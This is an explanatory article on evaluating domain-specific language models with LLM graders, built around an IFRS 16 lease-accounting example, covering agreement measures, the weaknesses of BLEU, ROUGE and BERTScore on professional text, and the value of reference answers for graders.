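# Grading a domain-specific language model with a stronger language model, and where experts must check

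## How one language model grades another

In LLM-as-a-judge, one large language model (LLM), a program that writes text in reply to a written instruction, scores the answers of another. The name comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of people to score chatbots' answers. The model that does the scoring is the grader, often called the judge in the literature and sometimes the teacher. The model whose answers it scores is the model under test, or informally the student. A team that has built a model for law, medicine or accounting often uses a grader because no simple program can mark a free-form answer and experts are expensive. An expert here is a person qualified in the subject whose verdict counts as the standard, although experts sometimes disagree.

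A hypothetical firm has tuned a small language model for accounting and wants to know how often its answers are right. One test question comes from BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions that finance professionals wrote for Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues' *No Free Labels* (2025). In the question, a business leases telephones for its sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. How does the lease affect its accounts for the year ended 31 December 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases?

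Because telephones count as low-value assets, the IFRS standard lets a business skip the full lease treatment and spread the payments evenly over the term. The payments come to $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense for that year is $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875. The business has paid $3,000 of that and must accrue (record as owed) the other $4,875.

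Now suppose the small model names the low-value exemption and explains it well, but then charges the full $10,500 to 2023 and accrues $7,500. The answer is wrong because the lease only began in April, and the grader has to catch the error even though the answer reads like a competent memo.

### What goes in and what comes out

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a grader as a function with four inputs and three outputs. The inputs are the type of evaluation (one answer alone, two side by side, or a whole list), the criteria, the answer to be graded and, optionally, a reference answer. The outputs are a result, an explanation, and feedback on how to improve the answer.

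For the lease question, the firm could use the prompt that Krumdick and colleagues wrote. It begins with instructions to act as an impartial judge of correctness and identify any mistakes. The question, the reference answer (with a statement that the reference is always correct) and the small model's answer follow, each between labels marking its start and end. The grader must explain its judgment, then write "Correct" or "Incorrect" in double square brackets. An ordinary script extracts the bracketed word and counts it. A good output would note that the reference has an expense of $7,875 where the answer has $10,500, trace the error to the missing nine-month adjustment, and end with "Incorrect".

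Some models can't reliably give their verdict in the required bracketed format. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as a grader, between 22.5 and 78.8 percent of its outputs broke the format, depending on the prompt. Krumdick and colleagues left Gemma 2 2B out of their set of graders for the same reason. Verdicts can also change from run to run, because a language model usually generates text with some randomness. Krumdick and colleagues therefore ran each judgement five times and took the majority verdict.

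The criteria matter more. Under the default MT-Bench prompt, the grader gives a single rating based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Krumdick and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that only correctness counts. Under the default prompt, the lease memo could still earn a respectable rating for its depth and detail.

### Single, pairwise and reference-guided grading

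In single grading, the grader receives one answer and scores it, either on a scale (1 to 10 in MT-Bench) or as correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Reference-guided grading adds a reference answer to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues list it as a separate format, but it can be combined with either of the other two.

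Pairwise grading is better at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so five models require 10 comparisons per question and twenty require 190. The order of the two answers can also sway the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order, it gave the same verdict in only 65 percent of cases. To correct for this, they ran both orders and called it a tie if the verdicts conflicted.

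Newer graders vary a lot in how much they favor an answer because of its position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. A grader with no position preference would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that rate, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away.

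A pairwise verdict does not establish that either answer is right, which is a problem for a professional model. If the small model charges $10,500 to 2023 and another model charges only the $3,000 paid in cash, both are wrong, but a grader with no tie option will still pick one. The firm therefore needs single grading to measure how often its model is right, though pairwise grading suits a choice between two versions of the model. Li and colleagues point out that converting one kind of result into the other is risky. A grader may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

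### Why teams use a grader at all

People use one language model to grade another mostly to save expert time. Each BFF-Bench question and its reference answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify, before anyone had marked a model's work. Marking can take longer still. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of real work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare finished work without telling them who or what had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The published results rest on nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At an hour each, that is nearly 2,000 hours of expert time per model, though somewhat less where an expert ranked several models in one sitting.

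A firm that retrains its model every few weeks can't pay experts to grade it each time. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a cheaper automated grader. It agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, and the team does not consider it a full substitute for them. In medicine, *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that a model took an average of 22 seconds to evaluate a clinical summary, while human evaluators took 600 seconds. Expert review remains the standard in clinical work, according to *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, but experts can't review as many outputs as developers need to check.

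The savings are only useful if the grader's verdicts can replace an expert's. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has accepted this substitution too quickly. Researchers usually validate a grader by its correlation with human ratings, but they have often collected those ratings under vague instructions, so a high correlation may only show that the grader agrees with a poor standard. This criticism seems fair for ratings of "fluency" or "relevance", but it has less force when the expert is checking whether an expense comes to $7,875.

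### Measuring agreement with experts

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of answers on which grader and expert give the same verdict. Graders became popular because of the agreement rate that Zheng and colleagues measured on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn chat questions. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people on answers from six models. GPT-4 agreed with these people 85 percent of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

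Both numbers, and so the figure of "over 80 percent", cover only the cases where both sides had a clear preference. They drop to 66 and 63 percent when ties are included and GPT-4's order-dependent verdicts are counted as ties. GPT-4 still did as well as a second person would have.

General chat is easier to grade than professional work. One MT-Bench question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Many different posts would be acceptable, and any careful reader can say which of two is better. The voters were mostly graduate students, who are suitable judges of a blog post but would not be of a lease. Many of the pairs were also lopsided, and agreement rose from 70 percent where two models were closely matched to nearly 100 percent where one was far better. By contrast, Krumdick and colleagues told their finance experts to mark an answer incorrect if its final figure or any intermediate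 step disagreed with the reference, and to forgive only rounding and minor omissions. The lease memo fails under that rule, but a grader that has learned to favour fluent, detailed text is likely to pass it.

An agreement rate also depends on how many experts the grader must match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a grader that scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

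A worse problem is that a useless grader can have a high agreement rate. Suppose experts pass 90 of the small model's 100 answers and the grader passes all 100. They agree on 90 answers, so the agreement rate is 90 percent, and yet the grader has not caught a single error. Cohen's kappa is meant to expose this. It corrects agreement for what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

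Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Here both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, and both would fail one with probability 0.1 × 0 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Two further measures show which kinds of mistakes a grader makes. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The table compares the grader that passes everything with a hypothetical one whose ten mistakes are more typical.

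| | Grader that passes everything | Grader that checks the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed, of 90 | 90 | 82 |
| Wrong answers failed, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 91% |
| True negative rate | 0% | 80% |

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all answers share one label. Chance agreement is then close to 1, so a handful of disagreements can bring kappa to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, kappa with Gemini-3-Flash as the grader was 0.85 for one kind of violation but slightly negative for two others, where violations were rare and raw agreement was still high. A low kappa can therefore result from a bad grader or from a sample with very few wrong answers.

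The true positive and true negative rates avoid this, because the first is calculated only from right answers and the second only from wrong ones. Suppose the firm's next model gets only 50 of the 100 questions right. The agreement rate of the grader that passes everything falls from 90 to 50 percent, though the grader hasn't changed, but its true positive and true negative rates stay at 100 and 0 percent. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for combining the two rates into Youden's J, which is their sum minus 1 (0 for the first grader in the table, 0.71 for the second). For professional work, the true negative rate is probably the one to look at first, since a wrong answer that passes may reach a client.

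Norman and colleagues reran MT-Bench with their 21 graders, some released as late as March 2026. Agreement rates were still 79 to 85 percent, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The agreement rates probably exclude ties while the kappas include them, which would explain much of the gap. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third among three evenly used labels (first answer, second answer, tie), but with that level of chance agreement, an 85 percent agreement rate gives a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would need an agreement rate of about 65 percent, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

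### What "stronger" can mean

The usual advice is to pick a grader stronger than the model under test. "Stronger" could mean better on general benchmarks, better in this profession, or able to answer this particular question, and a model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Krumdick and colleagues had experts mark several models' own answers. On math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B got 85 percent right and GPT-4o got 75 percent. On finance questions, GPT-4o got 68 percent and Llama got 46. Someone who chose a finance grader by the MT-Bench scores would have wrongly picked Llama. These are 2024 models, and the best current ones may well lead on both sets. Norman and colleagues found something similar when they ranked models as graders. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness instead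 of preference. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks in the study.

A grader that scores higher in a profession is better on average, but it can still be wrong on many questions. GPT-4o had the best finance score in that group and got about a third of the questions wrong. How far to trust a grader on a particular answer depends on whether it could have solved that question. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders without a correct reference answer agreed well with experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves.

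The firm's small model may be better at lease accounting than the grader, even if the grader is a general model that outperforms it at nearly everything else. If the grader would also have charged $10,500 to 2023, it will probably pass the memo unless its prompt includes the reference answer.

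## Why BLEU and ROUGE fail on professional text

BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a firm that has already written references could use these metrics instead of a grader model. Researchers devised BLEU in 2002 for machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 for summaries, and studies of medical and legal models still report both. They take little compute and give the same result every time. But they measure only wording, and in professional work a wrong answer can differ from a right one by a single digit.

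### How the scores work

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Suppose the reference answer to the lease question is "the accrued expense at year end is 4875 dollars". This answer has nine 1-grams (its words), eight 2-grams ("the accrued", "accrued expense" and so on), seven 3-grams and six 4-grams.

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Lee, Kim and Yoo (2026), in *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling*, give the formula for n-grams of each length n:

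p_n = clipped matches / all n-grams in the answer

Clipping limits the number of times an n-gram can count as a match to the number of times it occurs in the reference. It lowers p_1 for the answer "4875 4875 4875" from a perfect 1 to 1/3, because "4875" occurs only once in the reference. If there are several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

BLEU-4, the usual version, takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

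BLEU-4 = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/h), where r is the number of words in the reference and h the number in the answer. Without the penalty, a model could get high precision by writing only a few words likely to be in the reference. The BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, though many people multiply it by 100. If any of the four precisions is zero, so is the score. Software often avoids this by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones, or by pooling the counts across a whole test set.

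ROUGE-N also counts shared n-grams, but it was designed with recall in mind. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, which evaluates a model that drafts physicians' letters, describes the three versions in use:

recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of shared n-grams. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the answer.

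### Four answers to the lease question

Suppose the firm's model writes "the accrued expense at year end is 7875 dollars". That figure is the whole expense for 2023, without subtracting the $3,000 that the business has already paid. Eight of the nine words match. The wrong figure also breaks two 2-grams, two 3-grams and two 4-grams, so the four precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6. Their product is 0.317. The two sentences are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU-4 is the fourth root of that product, 0.75. The longest common subsequence has eight words, which gives a ROUGE-L of 8/9, or 0.89.

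Another version of the model writes "An accrual of 4875 must be booked on 31 December". This is correct, but it shares only "4875" with the reference. It has no matching 2-grams, so unsmoothed BLEU-4 is 0. ROUGE-1 recall is 1/9 and precision is 1/10, for an F1 of 0.11.

The table adds two more answers. The ROUGE figures are F1 scores.

| Answer | Right? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
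| the accrued expense at year end is 7875 dollars | No | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| the accrued expense at year end is not 4875 dollars | No | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| the accrued expense at year end was 4875 dollars | Yes | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| An accrual of 4875 must be booked on 31 December | Yes | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

By BLEU-4, both wrong answers beat both right ones. A script that only searched for "4875" would have marked three of the four correctly.

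BLEU and ROUGE fail mainly because they weight every word equally. An accountant reads the sentence for its figure, but in the formulas "4875" counts no more than "at". It can even count less. Changing "is" to "was" lowers BLEU-4 more than changing the figure does, only because "is" is further from the end of the sentence and so belongs to more n-grams. Adding "not" reverses the meaning, but ROUGE-L recall is still a perfect 1 because all nine words of the reference remain in order. The problem gets worse as answers get longer. A 300-word memo that matched its reference word for word except for one wrong figure in the middle would have a BLEU-4 score of 0.99.

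A paraphrase lowers a BLEU or ROUGE score far more than an error does. An accountant would accept "accrual" for "accrued expense" and "31 December" for "year end", but neither substitution earns any credit. Splitting long sentences, which is routine when people simplify legal text, can also distort the score. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which BLEU had little or no correlation with preserved meaning when sentences were split.

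More references would help. If the firm added the fourth answer, that exact sentence would score 1. But nobody can list every acceptable wording of a lease memo, and experts also accept answers that differ from their own in content. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026), oncologists wrote case summaries for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists discuss cancer patients, and rated summaries written by language models. They often gave high ratings to summaries that differed substantially from their own. One summary got 5 out of 5 on every criterion even though the reference was much more detailed. An overlap score would have penalised that summary for the details it left out.

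### How the scores compare with experts' ratings

Researchers test these metrics the same way they test graders, by measuring how well the metrics' scores correlate with experts' ratings. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, did this for questions about contracts. Their main dataset has about 1,000 questions and answers on nine types of contract, including leases, non-disclosure agreements and shareholders' agreements. They also used 150 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, and added 20 answers that they deliberately made wrong or partly wrong. Lawyers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for relevance, which here includes whether anything important is missing. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore (a metric based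 on word meaning, explained below) compared the answers with reference answers. The language-model graders checked them against the contract alone. One was the team's own structured grader, which splits an answer into separate claims and marks each one. The others were ready-made graders from DeepEval, an open-source testing toolkit. All the graders ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Correlation with lawyers' ratings | Relevance, main dataset | Correctness, main dataset | Relevance, LegalBench | Correctness, LegalBench |
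|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.248 | 0.158 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.107 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 0.170 |
| BERTScore | 0.174 | 0.164 | 0.055 | 0.128 |
| Better of two ready-made graders | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.018 |
| Structured grader | 0.370 | 0.259 | 0.354 | 0.700 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. BLEU-4 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in the lawyers' relevance ratings on the main dataset, and the structured grader for about 14 percent. The structured grader is much better but still a weak guide to any single answer. The ready-made graders did worse than BLEU-4 in all four columns, so replacing an overlap score with a language model doesn't in itself improve grading, and a lot depends on how the grader works.

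These numbers call for caution, partly because most of the authors work at Robin AI, which sells AI tools for contract work, and were testing their own method. They also warn that the correlations are unstable, because typically more than 90 percent of the answers were fully correct, so a change in one prediction can move the result a lot. The 20 planted errors probably account for part of the 0.700 on LegalBench. Enguehard and colleagues also report that, after rounding to quarter points, BLEU-4 gave the same correctness score as the lawyers 2 percent of the time on the main dataset, while the structured grader did so 95 percent of the time. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a BLEU of 0.3 does not mean that an answer is 30 percent correct, and a grader that gave every answer full marks would have matched the lawyers about 90 percent of the time.

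The correlations could be low partly because the lack of bad answers left little difference in quality for a metric to track. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test of this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*. They had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini translate 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten came from a theoretical work with two published English translations, and ten from a handbook of drug recipes that had never been translated into English. At least two specialists marked the errors in each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, then resolved their disagreements. Each minor error counted for 1 point, each major error for 5 and each critical error for 25. The team adjusted the total for length and subtracted it from 100.

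Specialists gave three translations from the drug handbook scores of 95.7, 97.9 and 97.8, but the translations' BLEU scores were 9.1, 13.8 and 17.6 percent. Someone who saw only the BLEU scores would have rejected work that the specialists considered nearly flawless. Galen's vocabulary explains some of the gap, because many of his terms have more than one good translation. *Pepsis* can be "concoction" or "digestion", but the reference can use only one. The handbook also had a single reference, written by a member of the team, while the theoretical work had two.

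BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.42 with the specialists' scores on the drug handbook, where all three models failed on two passages full of rare ingredients. On the theoretical work, where nearly all the translations were good, the correlation was −0.08, and none of the seven metrics in the study had a significant correlation. Overlap scores can detect very bad answers, but they can't rank answers that are all fairly good, which is usually what a team needs when choosing between two decent versions of its model.

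BLEU and ROUGE have a similar problem with clinical summaries, where the errors are more dangerous. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) had six open models summarise 30 patient records for a radiologist about to read an abdominal CT scan. Doctors wrote the references, and other experts rated the 180 summaries on six criteria. For relevance, the correlation with the experts' ratings was respectable, at 0.45 for BLEU and 0.46 for ROUGE-L. For hallucinations, meaning statements that the record does not support, it was only 0.11 and 0.19. One summary gave the patient's temperature as 39.0 °C when the record had 36.6 °C. As with the lease error, one wrong number in a long text hardly changes the overlap with the reference.

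The language models that Vasilev and colleagues used as graders did no better. Both were small enough to run on the hospital's own hardware, and they caught only two of the nine hallucinations that experts found in one model's summaries. The grader also missed the wrong temperature. A larger grader would probably have caught more, but a hospital that can't send records to an outside company may not be able to use one.

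Older clinical results support this. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, a review of models applied to health records, includes a table of earlier studies in which BLEU had a correlation of 0.41 with the overall quality of conclusions in PET scan reports, but only 0.13 with the correctness of clinical summaries and 0.08 with their conciseness.

### Where overlap scores do better

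The best recent case for BLEU and ROUGE comes from dental imaging. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a model that drafts reports on three-dimensional dental scans, and compared its drafts with reports by novice, intermediate and senior radiologists. Radiologists counted the omissions and errors in each report, and radiologists and treating clinicians ranked the reports from best (1) to worst. Reports with higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores tended to have fewer omissions (correlations of −0.45 to −0.48) and fewer errors (−0.32 to −0.36), and to be ranked closer to 1 by radiologists (−0.34 to −0.39) and clinicians (−0.53 to −0.56).

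These correlations are moderate but well above those for contracts. Dental reports follow a set structure and use a fairly fixed vocabulary, so there are fewer ways to write a good one. The writers also ranged from novices to senior specialists, and the Galen study suggests that a wide range of quality makes any metric look better. Word overlap should also detect omissions, because a report that leaves out a finding lacks the words that describe it.

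Even here, overlap was misleading about what mattered most, the quality of the model. The model's drafts had a BLEU-4 of 0.30, against 0.23 for the intermediate radiologists. But when radiologists rated the reports for clinical use, with lower scores being better, the intermediate radiologists scored 2.42 and the model 2.91. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's template-like phrasing raised its overlap without making its findings more accurate. They also describe the link between these metrics and clinicians' quality ratings as relatively weak, which seems inconsistent with the correlations they report.

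The senior radiologists' reports on the same scan reached a BLEU-4 of only 0.36, about a third of the maximum. A model's score of 0.30 therefore means little without a human score to compare it with. Scores also aren't comparable across languages. On the main test set, the same model had a BLEU-4 of 0.31 in Chinese and 0.13 in English.

Standardised vocabulary seems to raise BLEU. Lee and colleagues collected published BLEU scores for Korean–English translations in 14 subject areas. The scores ranged from 0.23 for Korean culture to 0.73 for one of the two technical collections, and they attribute the high score to technical terms that have one accepted translation. Different translation systems produced the different collections, which could account for some of the difference. But scores also varied within a single system. Google's neural translation system handled six of the areas, and its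 BLEU was 0.49 for regulations and 0.23 for Korean culture.

This is somewhat encouraging for law and accounting, where much of the vocabulary is fixed, but a higher BLEU score only shows that the wording is more predictable. Fixed vocabulary makes both right and wrong answers more likely to match the reference. In the lease example, the wrong answer scored well because it used the standard phrase "accrued expense at year end".

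### Whether BERTScore repairs the fault

BERTScore is meant to compare meanings instead of spellings. It uses BERT, an early language model, to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. To calculate recall, the program matches each word in the reference with the most similar word in the answer, measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and averages these similarities. For precision, it matches each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference. F1 combines the two as before.

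This helps with paraphrase, because "accrual" gets credit for being close to "accrued". In Vasilev and colleagues' study, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.57 with experts on relevance, the highest of any metric and slightly higher than that of the small language model used as a grader. On Galen's drug handbook it reached 0.85, twice the figure for BLEU-4.

BERTScore helps much less with accuracy. In the clinical study, its correlation with experts' findings on hallucinations was only 0.23. On the Galen passages where every translation was good, the correlation was −0.10, no better than BLEU's. For the contracts, BERTScore beat BLEU-4 on the main dataset but fell behind it on LegalBench. The answer "7875 dollars" would probably still score very high, since every other word is identical and two amounts of money in the same position are likely to have similar embeddings.

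In law, treating similar words as equivalent can be a mistake. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. Under Quebec law, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, and swapping the words in an insurance contract may change what it covers.

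Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from French-language insurance forms. Five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification kept the legal meaning. BERTScore correlated at 0.46 with their ratings and scored the text higher than the students did in 82 percent of cases. Its scores also never came close to zero on pairs of unrelated legal sentences, apparently because the sentences shared so much legal vocabulary.

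The test put BERTScore at a disadvantage by using an English model on French text. The 82 percent also partly reflects BERTScore's scale. Its values tend to bunch near the top of the range, so they look high beside almost any human rating. The averages for Galen's two works were 0.91 and 0.90, although the specialists' averages were 15 points apart. The students also often disagreed with one another. Still, a metric that tends to score too high is unsuitable for contracts, where the serious mistake is to pass a text whose legal meaning has changed.

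Training a metric on expert judgments can improve it. Beauchemin and colleagues trained their metric, JUDGEBERT, on some of the students' ratings, and its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the rest. But they tested it only on passages from the same insurance forms, so it may not work on other contracts. COMET, a translation metric also trained on human ratings, still gave 73 percent to a Galen translation that the specialists had scored at 0 out of 100. Its average for the whole drug handbook was 76 percent.

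### What overlap scores are still good for

Overlap scores are a good way to measure how much text two documents share. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* uses ROUGE-L to measure how heavily physicians edited a language model's drafts. Their finished notes had an average ROUGE-L of 0.83 with the drafts, and 0.69 with notes written by hand. One of the six physicians rewrote far more than the others, with a score of 0.54 against the drafts. These scores show how much of the model's text ended up in the finished notes, but not whether the notes were any good.

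The same property can help detect memorised text. Zainaldin and colleagues found that BLEU was about 47 percent lower on the untranslated drug handbook than on the work with published translations, even with the three hardest passages removed and the specialists' scores nearly level. The models may have seen the published translations in training and partly repeated them. A firm that suspected its test questions had leaked into its model's training data could run a similar check, but it would need the same number of references for both sets of texts, because that number also affects BLEU.

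*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* evaluated medical summaries with a version of ROUGE that penalises excessive length, partly because experts were scarce and partly because a paraphrased medical term can introduce an error that embeddings miss. The second reason is a fair argument for checking that certain terms are present, but a weaker one for scoring the whole summary with ROUGE, which gives a drug's name and the word "the" equal weight. Checking summaries against a list of required terms would be more direct.

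Overlap scores can also serve as a quick first filter. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest using them to flag low-scoring texts for closer review, which makes sense where some outputs may be disastrously bad. Some flagged answers might be harmless paraphrases, and the firm would still need to check a sample of the answers that pass, because a high score does not show that an answer is correct.

The most practical use may be to compare the new version's answers with the old version's after each retraining. If an answer is word for word the same, its earlier verdict still applies, so the firm only has to pay for grading the answers that changed. It should grade even those with the smallest changes, because a single different digit, such as a 7 in place of a 4, could change whether an answer is correct.

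## Whether the grader must know the answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a grader's own knowledge matters by having each grader answer the test questions as well as grade answers to them. They then compared each grader's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on questions it had missed.

### The *No Free Labels* experiment

The study appeared in 2025 and the team revised it in April 2026, but every model in it dates from 2024. The test combined the 160 finance questions of BFF-Bench with 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench whose reference answers the team had corrected. Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 answers to grade.

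Nine analysts at a financial services company did most of the marking, including all of it for the finance questions. They could look things up but not ask a chatbot. The team collected three labels for each answer ("Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure"), under the strict rule that fails the lease memo. All three labels agreed on "Correct" or "Incorrect" for only 54 percent of the answers, even though the markers had a reference answer. The team dropped the 14 percent of answers that had no majority for either verdict, which left 1,036 for single grading. For pairwise grading, it formed 604 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question.

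Five of the six models then each graded answers without a reference, with their own earlier answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between grader and experts in pairwise grading. "Knew" means the experts had marked the grader's own answer to the question correct, and "missed" means they had marked it incorrect.

| Grader | Knew, no reference | Knew, own answer | Knew, human reference | Missed, no reference | Missed, own answer | Missed, human reference |
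|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it could not. Using its own answer as the reference raised kappa to 0.86 on the questions it could answer but lowered it to 0.16 on the others. With a human reference, its kappa on the questions it could not answer rose to 0.83. Phi 4 graded no better than chance on the questions it had missed until it had a human reference.

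Chance might explain GPT-4o's drop from 0.30 to 0.16, since the margins of error are 0.09 and 0.08. But none of the five graders did better on missed questions when it used its own answer. In single grading, Llama and Qwen improved slightly, while GPT-4o got slightly worse.

This is probably because a grader without a reference compares each answer with the one it would have given. If it would have charged $10,500 for the telephone lease, it will pass the wrong memo and fail a correct one with $7,875. The grader may still notice the April start date when a good answer points it out. It is probably less likely to notice when the prompt includes its own mistaken answer as the reference, because it is also told that the reference is always correct.

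Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found more direct evidence for this. They had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, then choose between their own answer and another model's. The stronger models graded more accurately overall, but their accuracy fell further when their own answer was wrong. To test whether the graders were just recognising their own style, Mahbub and Feng had each grader reword the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's style. The graders then favoured their own wrong answers even more. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when style no longer distinguishes the answers, a grader picks the one it agrees with.

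GPT-4o had trouble grading the questions it had missed mostly because it didn't have the right answer. Those questions may also be harder to grade, but the human reference closed most of the gap without making them any easier. With the reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.92 on questions it knew and 0.83 on questions it had missed.

The agreement figures for human references may be somewhat too high, because the experts saw the same references as the grader and were told to treat them as correct. A grader and an expert who compare an answer with the same text will tend to agree, even where the text is wrong. An expert working without the references might agree with the grader less often.

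### Why a small grader can be enough

The smallest grader, Qwen 2.5 7B, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When given human references, it reached a kappa of 0.63 in single grading across all the questions, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. Its advantage was smaller in pairwise grading, where it scored 0.85 and GPT-4o scored 0.82 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

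GPT-4o had answered far more of the finance questions correctly than Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama was the better grader when both had human references, with a kappa of 0.78 in single grading against GPT-4o's 0.68. A grader that has the right answer mainly has to compare two texts, so its own knowledge of accounting matters less. The grader needs access to the right answer, but it doesn't have to be a large model.

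A grader can still be too small. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small graders, two models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer gave nearly random scores on both open-ended tests, with correlations below 0.08. A firm that must keep client files on its own computers could probably use a 7-billion-parameter grader with good references, but not one much smaller.

The grader also has to follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones that contradicted what the grader would have answered. Under the instructions, a grader should pass an answer that matches the reference and fail one that doesn't, even if the reference is odd. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o did this 98.5 percent of the time with the original references and 49.8 percent with the false ones, often rejecting answers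 that matched the reference exactly. When the false reference was the grader's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed. The graders could evidently compare an answer with a reference, but they often failed to when the reference contradicted what they had learned.

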